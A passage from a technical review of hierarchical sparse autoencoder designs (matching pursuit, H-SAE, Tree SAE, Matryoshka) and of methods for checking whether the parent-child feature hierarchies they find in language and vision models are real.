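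Costa and colleagues tested the design on 20 artificial features. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it only in some runs, and showed it in two of the four runs that the paper displays for perpendicular features. The Matryoshka autoencoders were trained for 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in the original Matryoshka experiment, which may explain some of these failures. Matching pursuit recovered every feature when siblings were perpendicular or had a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, it kept the levels separate but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

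It is unclear how much of this success came from choosing latents in sequence. The other designs had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents per input, whereas matching pursuit could continue until little of the activation was left, so it gained less from merging a parent with its child. It was also the only design with identical encoder and decoder directions, and in earlier toy experiments, making them identical was enough to remove absorption.

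Matching pursuit can favour an absorbing latent if the dictionary contains one. On an input with both *animal* and *elephant*, a latent pointing halfway between them has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation, compared with 1 for a pure animal latent. The encoder therefore selects the mixed latent first, which leaves no residual for the animal latent to reconstruct.

This might be why the design did badly on a real language model. Cao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs they compared but much worse absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Costa and colleagues worked mainly with vision models, where matching pursuit explained more variance at the same sparsity. Their language experiments used one small model trained on children's stories and measured reconstruction and overlap between latents, but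 didn't test whether the latents formed a hierarchy. They present the design as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear features rather than as a better autoencoder.

### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the parent-child relation into the network. Their H-SAE has an ordinary dictionary at the top level. Each top-level latent also has an "expert", a dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents that operates only when the parent fires. The reconstruction is

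â = Σ (z_j d_j + U_j s_j)

The sum covers the 32 active top-level latents. For each one, z_j is its activation and d_j is its decoder direction. The expert operates in a space of four or eight dimensions, where s_j is the contribution of its single active sublatent. The matrix U_j maps s_j back to the model's full space. If the parent represents *dog*, the sublatent only has to add what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

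A sublatent could still reconstruct most of what its parent should, while the parent activates only weakly. To discourage this, Muchane and colleagues add a second reconstruction error, computed from the top-level latents alone and given a tenth of the weight.

They trained H-SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder at every dictionary size tested. With 64 sublatents per expert, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation. However, the standard autoencoder had 32 active latents, while H-SAE had 32 active top-level latents plus a sublatent for each, so some improvement would be likely even if the sublatents were unrelated to their parents.

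First-letter absorption was also lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. A translation test is more interesting because it concerns meaning and does not depend on the assigned pairs. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The table shows their scores converted to the average number of shared latents.

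| Languages | H-SAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The gain is modest but consistent. It suggests that the top-level latents depend less on the language of the text, though it doesn't show whether the sublatents belong under their parents.

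Muchane and colleagues rely on examples for this. A latent for airports has sublatents for American airports, the size of airports and the word "airport". A latent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has one for places such as Stanford. These groupings are sensible, but some of the sublatents are not types of the parent concept, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area.

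Muchane and colleagues also show only examples with strong activations. Each active expert selects one sublatent whether or not any fits, and when the researchers applied the design to Gemma's vocabulary vectors, most of the selected sublatents were barely active. One exception was "Chicago", for which a latent for American states had a relevant and fairly active sublatent for Midwestern states. A search that counted every nonzero activation would include many sublatents that don't fit.

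*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts H-SAE for image classifiers. Its version, HiSAE, lets several sublatents fire under each parent. HiSAE starts from concepts that people have labelled, then divides them twice without further labels. In a dataset of artificial kitchen scenes, for example, it can find apples and then red apples.

A classifier trained on the discovered concepts identified the first level with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and the second with 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages somewhat overstate performance because Hill and colleagues kept only concepts that had matched a known one with a score above 0.7. No one has shown that the design finds hierarchies in a language model, and it needs labels at the top, which would be a serious obstacle for concepts like deception.

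### How a Tree SAE works

Cao and colleagues drop the separate experts and arrange a single dictionary into layers. A latent can have a parent in any earlier layer, or it can belong directly to an imaginary root that is always active. Except for children of the root, a latent's activation is

f*_c = f_c if f*_p > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here f_c is the activation the encoder would normally give the child, and f*_p is the parent's final activation. The rule applies at each level, so a latent in the fourth layer may need three ancestors to fire first.

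This prevents the simplest form of absorption. If the elephant latent is a child of the animal latent, it can't fire where the animal latent is inactive. But a latent elsewhere in the tree could still absorb the animal direction. The animal latent could also fire very weakly, just enough to let the elephant latent fire, while the elephant latent supplies most of the animal direction.

The loss discourages such empty parents. It adds up the reconstruction errors after the first layer, after the first two layers, and so on, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Cao and colleagues analyse the effect for one parent and one child. Let S_p and S_c be the dot products of the parent's and child's decoders with the true direction of the child's concept. When the decoders are perpendicular, and leaving out a constant scale, the losses are

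standard: 1 − S_p² − S_c²

cumulative: 2 − 2S_p² − S_c²

If the child's decoder matches the concept perfectly and the parent's is unrelated, the standard loss is 0, so training has nothing to reduce. The cumulative loss is 1, and it falls as the parent turns towards the child's concept. It reaches 0 when the parent represents the concept by itself and the child adds nothing, an outcome Cao and colleagues recognise. A parent with several different children can't match all of them, but the proof covers only one child.

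### Moving children to new parents

A fixed tree would leave many latents attached to parents that rarely fire. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign children during training, at first every 3,000 steps and later less often. They move only dead children, those that have not fired for 10 million tokens.

The number of children a parent should have depends on its capacity, C, which is the total training loss on the tokens where the parent fires. If a parent has k children, each child's payoff is C/k. The procedure makes the smallest payoff as large as possible by assigning each new child to the parent with the highest C/(k + 1). For example, if three parents have capacities of 120, 60 and 20, the procedure assigns four children by giving three to the first parent, one to the second and none to the third.

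This rule does not take meaning into account. If two parents have the same average loss per token, one that fires on 20 per cent of tokens can get a hundred times as many children as one that fires on 0.2 per cent. The rule would therefore tend to give many children to a dense, uninterpretable latent like latent 3098 from a Tree SAE.

Reassignment did help keep latents alive. In one test with four layers and an L0 of 32, the share of dead latents fell almost to zero in every layer by step 40,000. Without reassignment, 8 per cent of the latents in one layer were still dead. Both runs used an extra loss in every layer to revive dead latents. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues applied that loss only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. They list the high number of dead latents as a limitation and suggest a softer gate might help.

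About halfway through training, they also moved any remaining dead latents to the root. These latents no longer had a parent and could fire freely, so the finished dictionary is only partly a hierarchy.

### The parent-child test on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries of 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. The two-layer Tree SAE had 6,144 latents in its first layer and 18,432 in its second. The four-layer version had 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 latents in its first to fourth layers. For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and TopK autoencoders.

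They sampled 100 parent latents from the half of each dictionary that fired most often. For the Tree SAEs, they looked up the assigned children and searched for others by activation coverage. For the other designs, they could only search. They then applied their reconstruction condition, which requires both decoders to be among the five most similar to the child's probe. A random latent would be among those five about once in 4,900 times, so passing by chance is unlikely.

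A substantially higher share of pairs passed in the Tree SAEs than in any other design. This was true even when the pairs were chosen by coverage instead of taken from the assigned tree, although the assigned pairs did slightly better. Some assigned pairs still failed, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that training does not fully enforce their condition.

The comparison probably favours the Tree SAE somewhat, because Cao and colleagues searched every design with the version of coverage that had worked best on Tree SAEs. More seriously, the gate can affect the probe.

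Suppose *sport* is present on 5 per cent of tokens, and 30 per cent of the mentions of gloves occur in text about sport. An ordinary glove latent fires on every mention of gloves. The sport latent is active on only 30 per cent of those mentions, a coverage of 0.30, so a search would reject the pair. If a Tree SAE makes the glove latent a child of the sport latent, the glove latent can fire only on gloves in sports text, and coverage rises to 1.

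The gate also raises the reconstruction score. The example again assumes that the two directions are perpendicular and uses a difference in means as the probe. Without the gate, the probe contains 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 units of *sport* for each unit of *glove*, which gives a score of 0.24. With the gate, it contains 0.95 units, and the score is 0.69. The gate changes the child's concept from gloves to gloves in sport, which does imply *sport*. The pair correctly describes the two latents, but it isn't evidence that the language model represents *glove* as a child of *sport*.

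The other results depend less on the assigned pairs. On first letters, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka autoencoders and much less than TopK autoencoders, and they reconstructed activations better than both. Their advantage over Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting was clearest with about 6,000 latents and largely disappeared with 49,000.

Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were not copies of one another. But the second layer of the two-layer model had only 6 to 11 active latents per token, so siblings had few chances to fire together. Cao and colleagues also show individual trees, including one that separates company names from a broader group and then divides them further. These examples suggest that the tree can be useful for browsing, whether or not the model has the same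 structure.

### When the architecture supplies the tree

Activation coverage is useful evidence in an ordinary autoencoder because the parent and child latents could have fired separately. In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, an assigned child cannot fire without its parent, so perfect coverage is not evidence about the language model. The number of pairs is also partly a design choice. An H-SAE with about 16,000 top-level latents and 16 sublatents for each has about 260,000 parent-child pairs, whatever data it trains on.

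*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that the structure of an encoder limits which regions of activation space its latents can pick out. An autoencoder can therefore give each concept its own latent only if the concepts are arranged in a way that suits the encoder. The tree designs assume that each child has one parent and never appears without it. If a model represents *penguin* as both a bird and an Antarctic animal, a Tree SAE has to choose one parent or divide penguins between two latents. The toy experiments could not reveal this problem because their features already formed trees.

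This objection applies less to Matryoshka autoencoders. Their loss encourages early latents to stay active but doesn't determine which later latents fire with them, so coverage can still fail. If a general latent for female words fires on "Lily", that is some evidence that the general direction is present in the model at that token. It is weaker evidence that the model treats *female* as the parent of *Lily*, since a feature merely associated with *Lily* could produce the same pattern.

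Training the autoencoder more than once could help separate the language model's structure from the autoencoder's. If one run puts gloves under sport and another puts them under clothing, at least one placement depends on something other than the language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful features across runs or levels of sparsity. In an independent comparison on images, Grandien and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders provide a basis for sensible hierarchies but that good hierarchical structure remains hard to establish.

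## Checking a discovered hierarchy when no labels exist

Grandien and colleagues reached that conclusion without a list of correct parents. They set requirements for a good hierarchy, turned each into a score that needs no labels, and applied the scores to six kinds of autoencoder. All their inputs were images, so the results apply to text only by analogy. The scores are of wider interest because anyone who finds a hierarchy in a language model has the same problem of checking it.

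### What a good hierarchy should satisfy

The example is a parent latent for *tennis* with children such as *tennis racket* and *tennis serve*. In the table, p is the parent, c is a child, and a_p and a_c are their activations on one input.

| Requirement | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | Is the child more specific than the parent? | 1 if m(p) < m(c), otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | Do the parent's children resemble one another? | Average cosine similarity between pairs of children |
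| Activation implication | Does the parent fire whenever the child does? | P(p fires, given that c fires) |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, is the parent at least as strong? | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given that both fire) |
| Frequent refinement | When the parent fires, does some child fire too? | P(at least one child fires, given that p fires) |
| Conditional correlation | Does the parent fire more strongly when its children do? | Rank correlation between a_p and the largest a_c, on inputs where a child fires |

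The measure of specificity, m, is called the monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both:

m = Σ wᵢwⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

Here eᵢ is an image encoder's vector for image i, and wᵢ is the latent's activation on that image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A racket latent scores high because it fires on images that look very similar, while a tennis latent scores lower because it also fires on courts, players and trophies. For sibling similarity, each child's vector is a weighted average over the 20 images that activate it most strongly.

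Frequent refinement and activation dominance are only tendencies. A picture may show tennis without showing anything else that has its own latent, and a racket may be easy to recognise when the sport is not.

Conditional correlation is meant to detect soft absorption. Suppose that on three images a parent feature has strengths of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, while its child has strengths of 1, 2 and 3. If each latent matches its feature, the correlation between the two latents is 1. Now suppose the child latent also contributes to the parent's direction, at half its own strength. The parent latent then supplies only the remaining 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9, and the correlation becomes −1. Activation implication stays at 1 despite the absorption, because the parent latent still fires on every image.

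### Six autoencoders on images

Grandien and colleagues used CC3M, a large collection of captioned images. They set aside 500,000 images for building the hierarchies and another 500,000 for scoring them, and trained the autoencoders on the rest. They took activations from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images alone) and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that handles both text and images. Even with Gemma, they used only image-patch activations and gave the model no text. Each autoencoder had about 6,144 latents, and they trained each kind three times.

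Two of the designs are Matryoshka autoencoders. One nests dictionaries of different sizes, as in Bussmann and colleagues' version. The other nests levels of sparsity: it has a single dictionary, but must reconstruct the input with 64 active latents, with 128, and so on up to all 6,144. EWG-SAE divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The remaining designs are TopK, matching pursuit and H-SAE. H-SAE comes with its own tree, and for the others the researchers linked latents that fire together. These are the average results on CLIP:

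| Design | Latents in the graph | Latents with children | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Most of the hierarchies are therefore little more than a layer of parents and a layer of children. Only nested sparsity put a substantial share of its latents any deeper. The pattern was broadly similar with the other two encoders, although DINOv2's graphs were smaller.

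The ordinary TopK autoencoder did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so even a design with no built-in hierarchy learned latents that fit into one. It did worse on the firing scores because its parent latents rarely fired together with any of their children, and when they did, the two activations were poorly matched in strength.

H-SAE had the opposite result. Its parents and children consistently fired together, as the design requires, but its latents were barely more coherent than random sets of images. Its abstractness score was close to zero, compared with 0.5 for chance, so the children were almost always less specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the strongest images for one child had nothing obvious in common.

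Muchane and colleagues' examples from a language model looked much more sensible. Both findings can be right because the studies differed. Those examples all had strong activations, while Grandien and colleagues averaged over every pair and used a much smaller autoencoder on images. H-SAE must also choose a child at every firing, which could fill the children with unrelated images.

The two Matryoshka designs had different weaknesses. Nested dictionaries produced mostly abstract latents, and a child was about as likely to be less specific than its parent as more specific. Nested sparsity produced specific children that often fired with general parents, but specificity clearly increased only from the first level to the second. It also produced many near-copies. For about 1,700 of its latents on CLIP, the closest sibling fired on more than half of the inputs where either fired. The whole graph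 contains only about twice that many latents, so some of its depth may come from redundant latents rather than finer levels of meaning.

Every design that produced a graph showed soft absorption, in which a parent fires more weakly as its children fire more strongly. The average conditional correlation was above zero, but each design had a substantial number of families with this pattern. Matryoshka training reduced complete absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without a meaningful structure.

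Absorption may not explain every negative correlation. The researchers normalised the vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 before training. If this gave all the vectors about the same length, a larger child component would tend to come with a smaller parent component, even in a perfect autoencoder.

### How far to trust the scores

The activation implication score is partly circular. Grandien and colleagues chose the pairs with a weighted version of the same measure, so they were bound to score well. Scoring the pairs on new images shows that the links are stable, but not that they are meaningful. When the graphs were built with masked cosine similarity instead, activation implication fell substantially.

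That change also gave matching pursuit a graph of 504 latents. The parents fired on only 12 per cent of their children's firings, and only 3 per cent of the children were more specific than their parents. Yet the graph scored well on activation dominance (0.94), conditional correlation (0.34) and sibling similarity (0.80, compared with 0.65 for randomly chosen latents). Grandien and colleagues therefore treat the scores as cumulative, so the firing scores mean little unless the parents and children are related in meaning, which in turn requires coherent latents.

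Scores for meaning depend on the encoder that compares the images. On CLIP, random pairs of latents have a similarity of about 0.6 in most designs but 0.85 in H-SAE. A likely reason is that latents that fire on unrelated images have average vectors close to the average of the whole dataset, which makes them similar to each other. So a sibling similarity of 0.8 would be good for TopK but worse than chance for H-SAE.

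CLIP's training on captions brought swimming pools and billiards together in the *pool* family, and the similarity scores may not reveal this kind of error. The random baselines (about 0.6 for CLIP and 0.03 for DINOv2) suggest that the researchers judged each autoencoder with the same encoder that supplied its activations. If so, the confusion that grouped the siblings would also make them score as similar.

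*SAE++* (2026) scores siblings in much the same way but takes the vectors from a fixed vision model. Scoring with a separate model might lead to rejecting the *pool* family, even if that family correctly describes CLIP.

To test whether the scores are meaningful, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose classes form a known hierarchy. They treated each class as a perfect latent that fires only on images in that class, and on all of them. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of pairs, and sibling similarity was 0.86. The first result is good evidence that the abstractness score can detect when a parent and child have been swapped.

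The check is much weaker evidence that the score can detect a false parent. Suppose pictures of beagles have an average similarity of 0.8, pictures of poodles 0.7, and mixed pairs 0.6. A class that combines equal numbers of both scores about 0.68, which is lower than either breed's score, so it passes as their parent. If teapots with the same internal similarity replace the poodles, and mixed pairs average only 0.3, the combined class scores about 0.53 and passes by a wider margin. Sibling similarity should catch the teapots, but the researchers don't report what random groups of ImageNet classes would score. The check also doesn't test the four firing scores.

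Using whole passages instead of images would raise a further difficulty. A latent for the word "short" would fire in passages on every subject, so it would look more abstract than a latent for cooking. It might look no more specific than a latent for words starting with S, even though it clearly is. Comparing activations at single tokens would reduce this problem, but those activations come from the model under study, so the comparison would again reflect that model's errors.

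### The firing scores on text

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, measured activation implication in language models. They trained four autoencoders together on Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assigned most latents a parent in the next smaller autoencoder. Their design, HSAE, is different from the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested. In one of its trees, a latent for time in general has a child for the scale of days. That child has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day.

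On average, the parent fired on 77 per cent of a child's firings. When Luo and colleagues trained the four autoencoders separately and matched the latents afterwards, the figure was 66 per cent. Both figures are far above chance, since an average latent in the smallest autoencoder fires on only about 2.4 per cent of tokens. But on Qwen3 4B they were 35 and 31 per cent, so the typical parent was inactive for about two-thirds of its child's firings.

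The HSAE's loss penalises any difference between a parent's output and the sum of its children's outputs, so its gain over separate training is not independent evidence of a better hierarchy. The separate autoencoders' 66 per cent is more informative, because nothing in their training rewarded parents and children for firing together.

These figures also depend on sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured how often latents for a first letter fire with latents for a two-letter prefix, such as "st" within S. In Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents, the rate rose from 41 to 91 per cent as L0 went from 40 to 160. Luo and colleagues' rate fell slightly, from 77 to 75 per cent, as L0 went from 50 to 100. They paired latents across dictionaries by encoder similarity, so the two trends need not conflict. But a hierarchy score is hard to interpret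 without its L0, and two designs should be compared at the same L0.

### Data with a known hierarchy

The true features in synthetic data are known, so researchers can compare them with the features an autoencoder finds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each on their benchmark of 128 artificial trees, then matched every latent to a true feature. Matryoshka autoencoders detected their features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. The same designs led when the trees had up to six levels below the top instead of three.

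Although the data contains a hierarchy, these scores evaluate latents one at a time, so none of them measures whether a search of the finished autoencoder would find the right parents. A score for pairs would also have to allow for features the autoencoder has no room to learn. The benchmark has 10,752 parent-child pairs, but an autoencoder that learned exactly the 4,096 most common features would contain both members of only 3,968 of those pairs.

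The benchmark could test hierarchy scores as well as autoencoders. Its top-level features and their children have nearly equal average strengths, at about 5, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. An autoencoder that recovered all these features exactly would therefore have an activation dominance only slightly above 0.5, so a low dominance score does not by itself indicate absorption. Conditional correlation would be positive, as required, but only because the designers made the strengths rise and fall together.

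*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested several of SAEBench's scores on 35 autoencoders trained on the same artificial data, along with a perfect autoencoder and deliberately damaged ones. Two scores that had been in standard use, both measuring the effect of deleting latents, proved unreliable. One got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and the other could be negatively correlated with true quality. Nobody appears to have tested the hierarchy scores this way.

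A search for parent features should also be tested on data that has none. The artificial features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* could be used for this, since each one activates at random and doesn't depend on a parent. Any parent the search found there would be a false positive, and counting these would show how much of a real graph could be noise.

### Random siblings and interventions

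In a real model, researchers can replace a parent's children with children from other families and check whether the score drops. When Zhang and colleagues did this for WordNet families, their two main results fell outside the range of the random groupings. A third measure, which used the family's average direction at layer 11, fell within that range (p = 0.108), so a result can fail this control.

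A comparison with random siblings can rule out that any group of words would do as well. But real siblings also differ from random ones in ways unrelated to having a common parent. Zhang and colleagues list token frequency, decoder vector length, depth in WordNet and similarity of wording as properties they did not match jointly. The comparison also can't distinguish a parent from a topic. *Glacier*, *beach* and *hotel* would score higher than three random words as children of *travel*, because all three often appear in travel writing.

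Interventions test whether a direction affects the model's output. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a family's parent direction made Pythia-160M favour the parent category, and that reversing the direction had nearly as large an opposite effect. Removing the direction had only about a sixth of the effect of adding it. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the model, but gives little evidence that the model normally depends on it.

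The child directions had the same effect as the parent directions, which is unsurprising if each child direction contains its parent's. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues propose first removing the parent's component from the child direction, so that the two are perpendicular. For *elephant*, the remaining part should raise the probability of elephants relative to other animals without raising the probability of animals in general. Shafran and colleagues found roughly this pattern for weekday names.

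Even a clean result of this kind would leave some doubt about whether the specific feature is a kind of the general one. A *travel* direction might make words for glaciers, beaches and hotels all more likely, while a *glacier* direction made only the glacier words more likely. The intervention would then show that one direction is more general than the other, even though a glacier is not a kind of travel.

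### Asking a language model or a person

Researchers can ask a language model directly whether a parent-child relation holds between two latents. Luo and colleagues gave 5,000 parent-child pairs to Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba. For each latent, they included ten of the text sequences with the strongest activations and five more sampled in proportion to activation, with the relevant tokens marked. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the child's concept was a subset or more specific version of the parent's. It answered yes significantly more often for the HSAE's pairs than for pairs from separately trained autoencoders.

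Luo and colleagues did not ask Qwen3-Max which latent was the parent, so a tree that put *science* under *biology* could get full marks. This is a serious omission because even a strong judge has difficulty identifying the parent. When Wittenmayer and colleagues asked a language model to name it, the model found no clear parent in almost half of the pairs whose concepts were coherent. Luo and colleagues also don't report how often Qwen3-Max answered yes for random pairs, or for pairs that were related but not hierarchical.

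A judge of this kind misses different problems than activation coverage does. It could reject the time latent as a parent of "Republican" and "Democrat", because the latent fires only weakly on those words and they would seldom appear among its examples. It could also accept *animal* as a parent of *elephant* after full absorption, because the animal latent's examples would show dogs and giraffes, and elephants belong in the same category. For the same reason, it would miss that the animal latent never fires on elephants, which is what someone using the latent as a detector most needs to know.

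Researchers can't use synthetic data to measure how often such judges are wrong, because the artificial features have no meanings to interpret. For this reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* had to leave SAEBench's automated interpretation score out of its comparison with true features. It did find the score repeatable, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 across five runs on one autoencoder, but a judge can be that consistent and still make the same mistake every time. Researchers could partly test a judge on pairs from a reference work, if they included reversed pairs and pairs that are merely associated, but a language model used as the judge was probably trained on that work.

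Human raters can check the language model's answers, but they need the same controls, including random pairs like the ones Sanderson and Croft used. Raters also see only a sample of the inputs on which each latent fires, so they too could miss a parent that doesn't fire when its children do.
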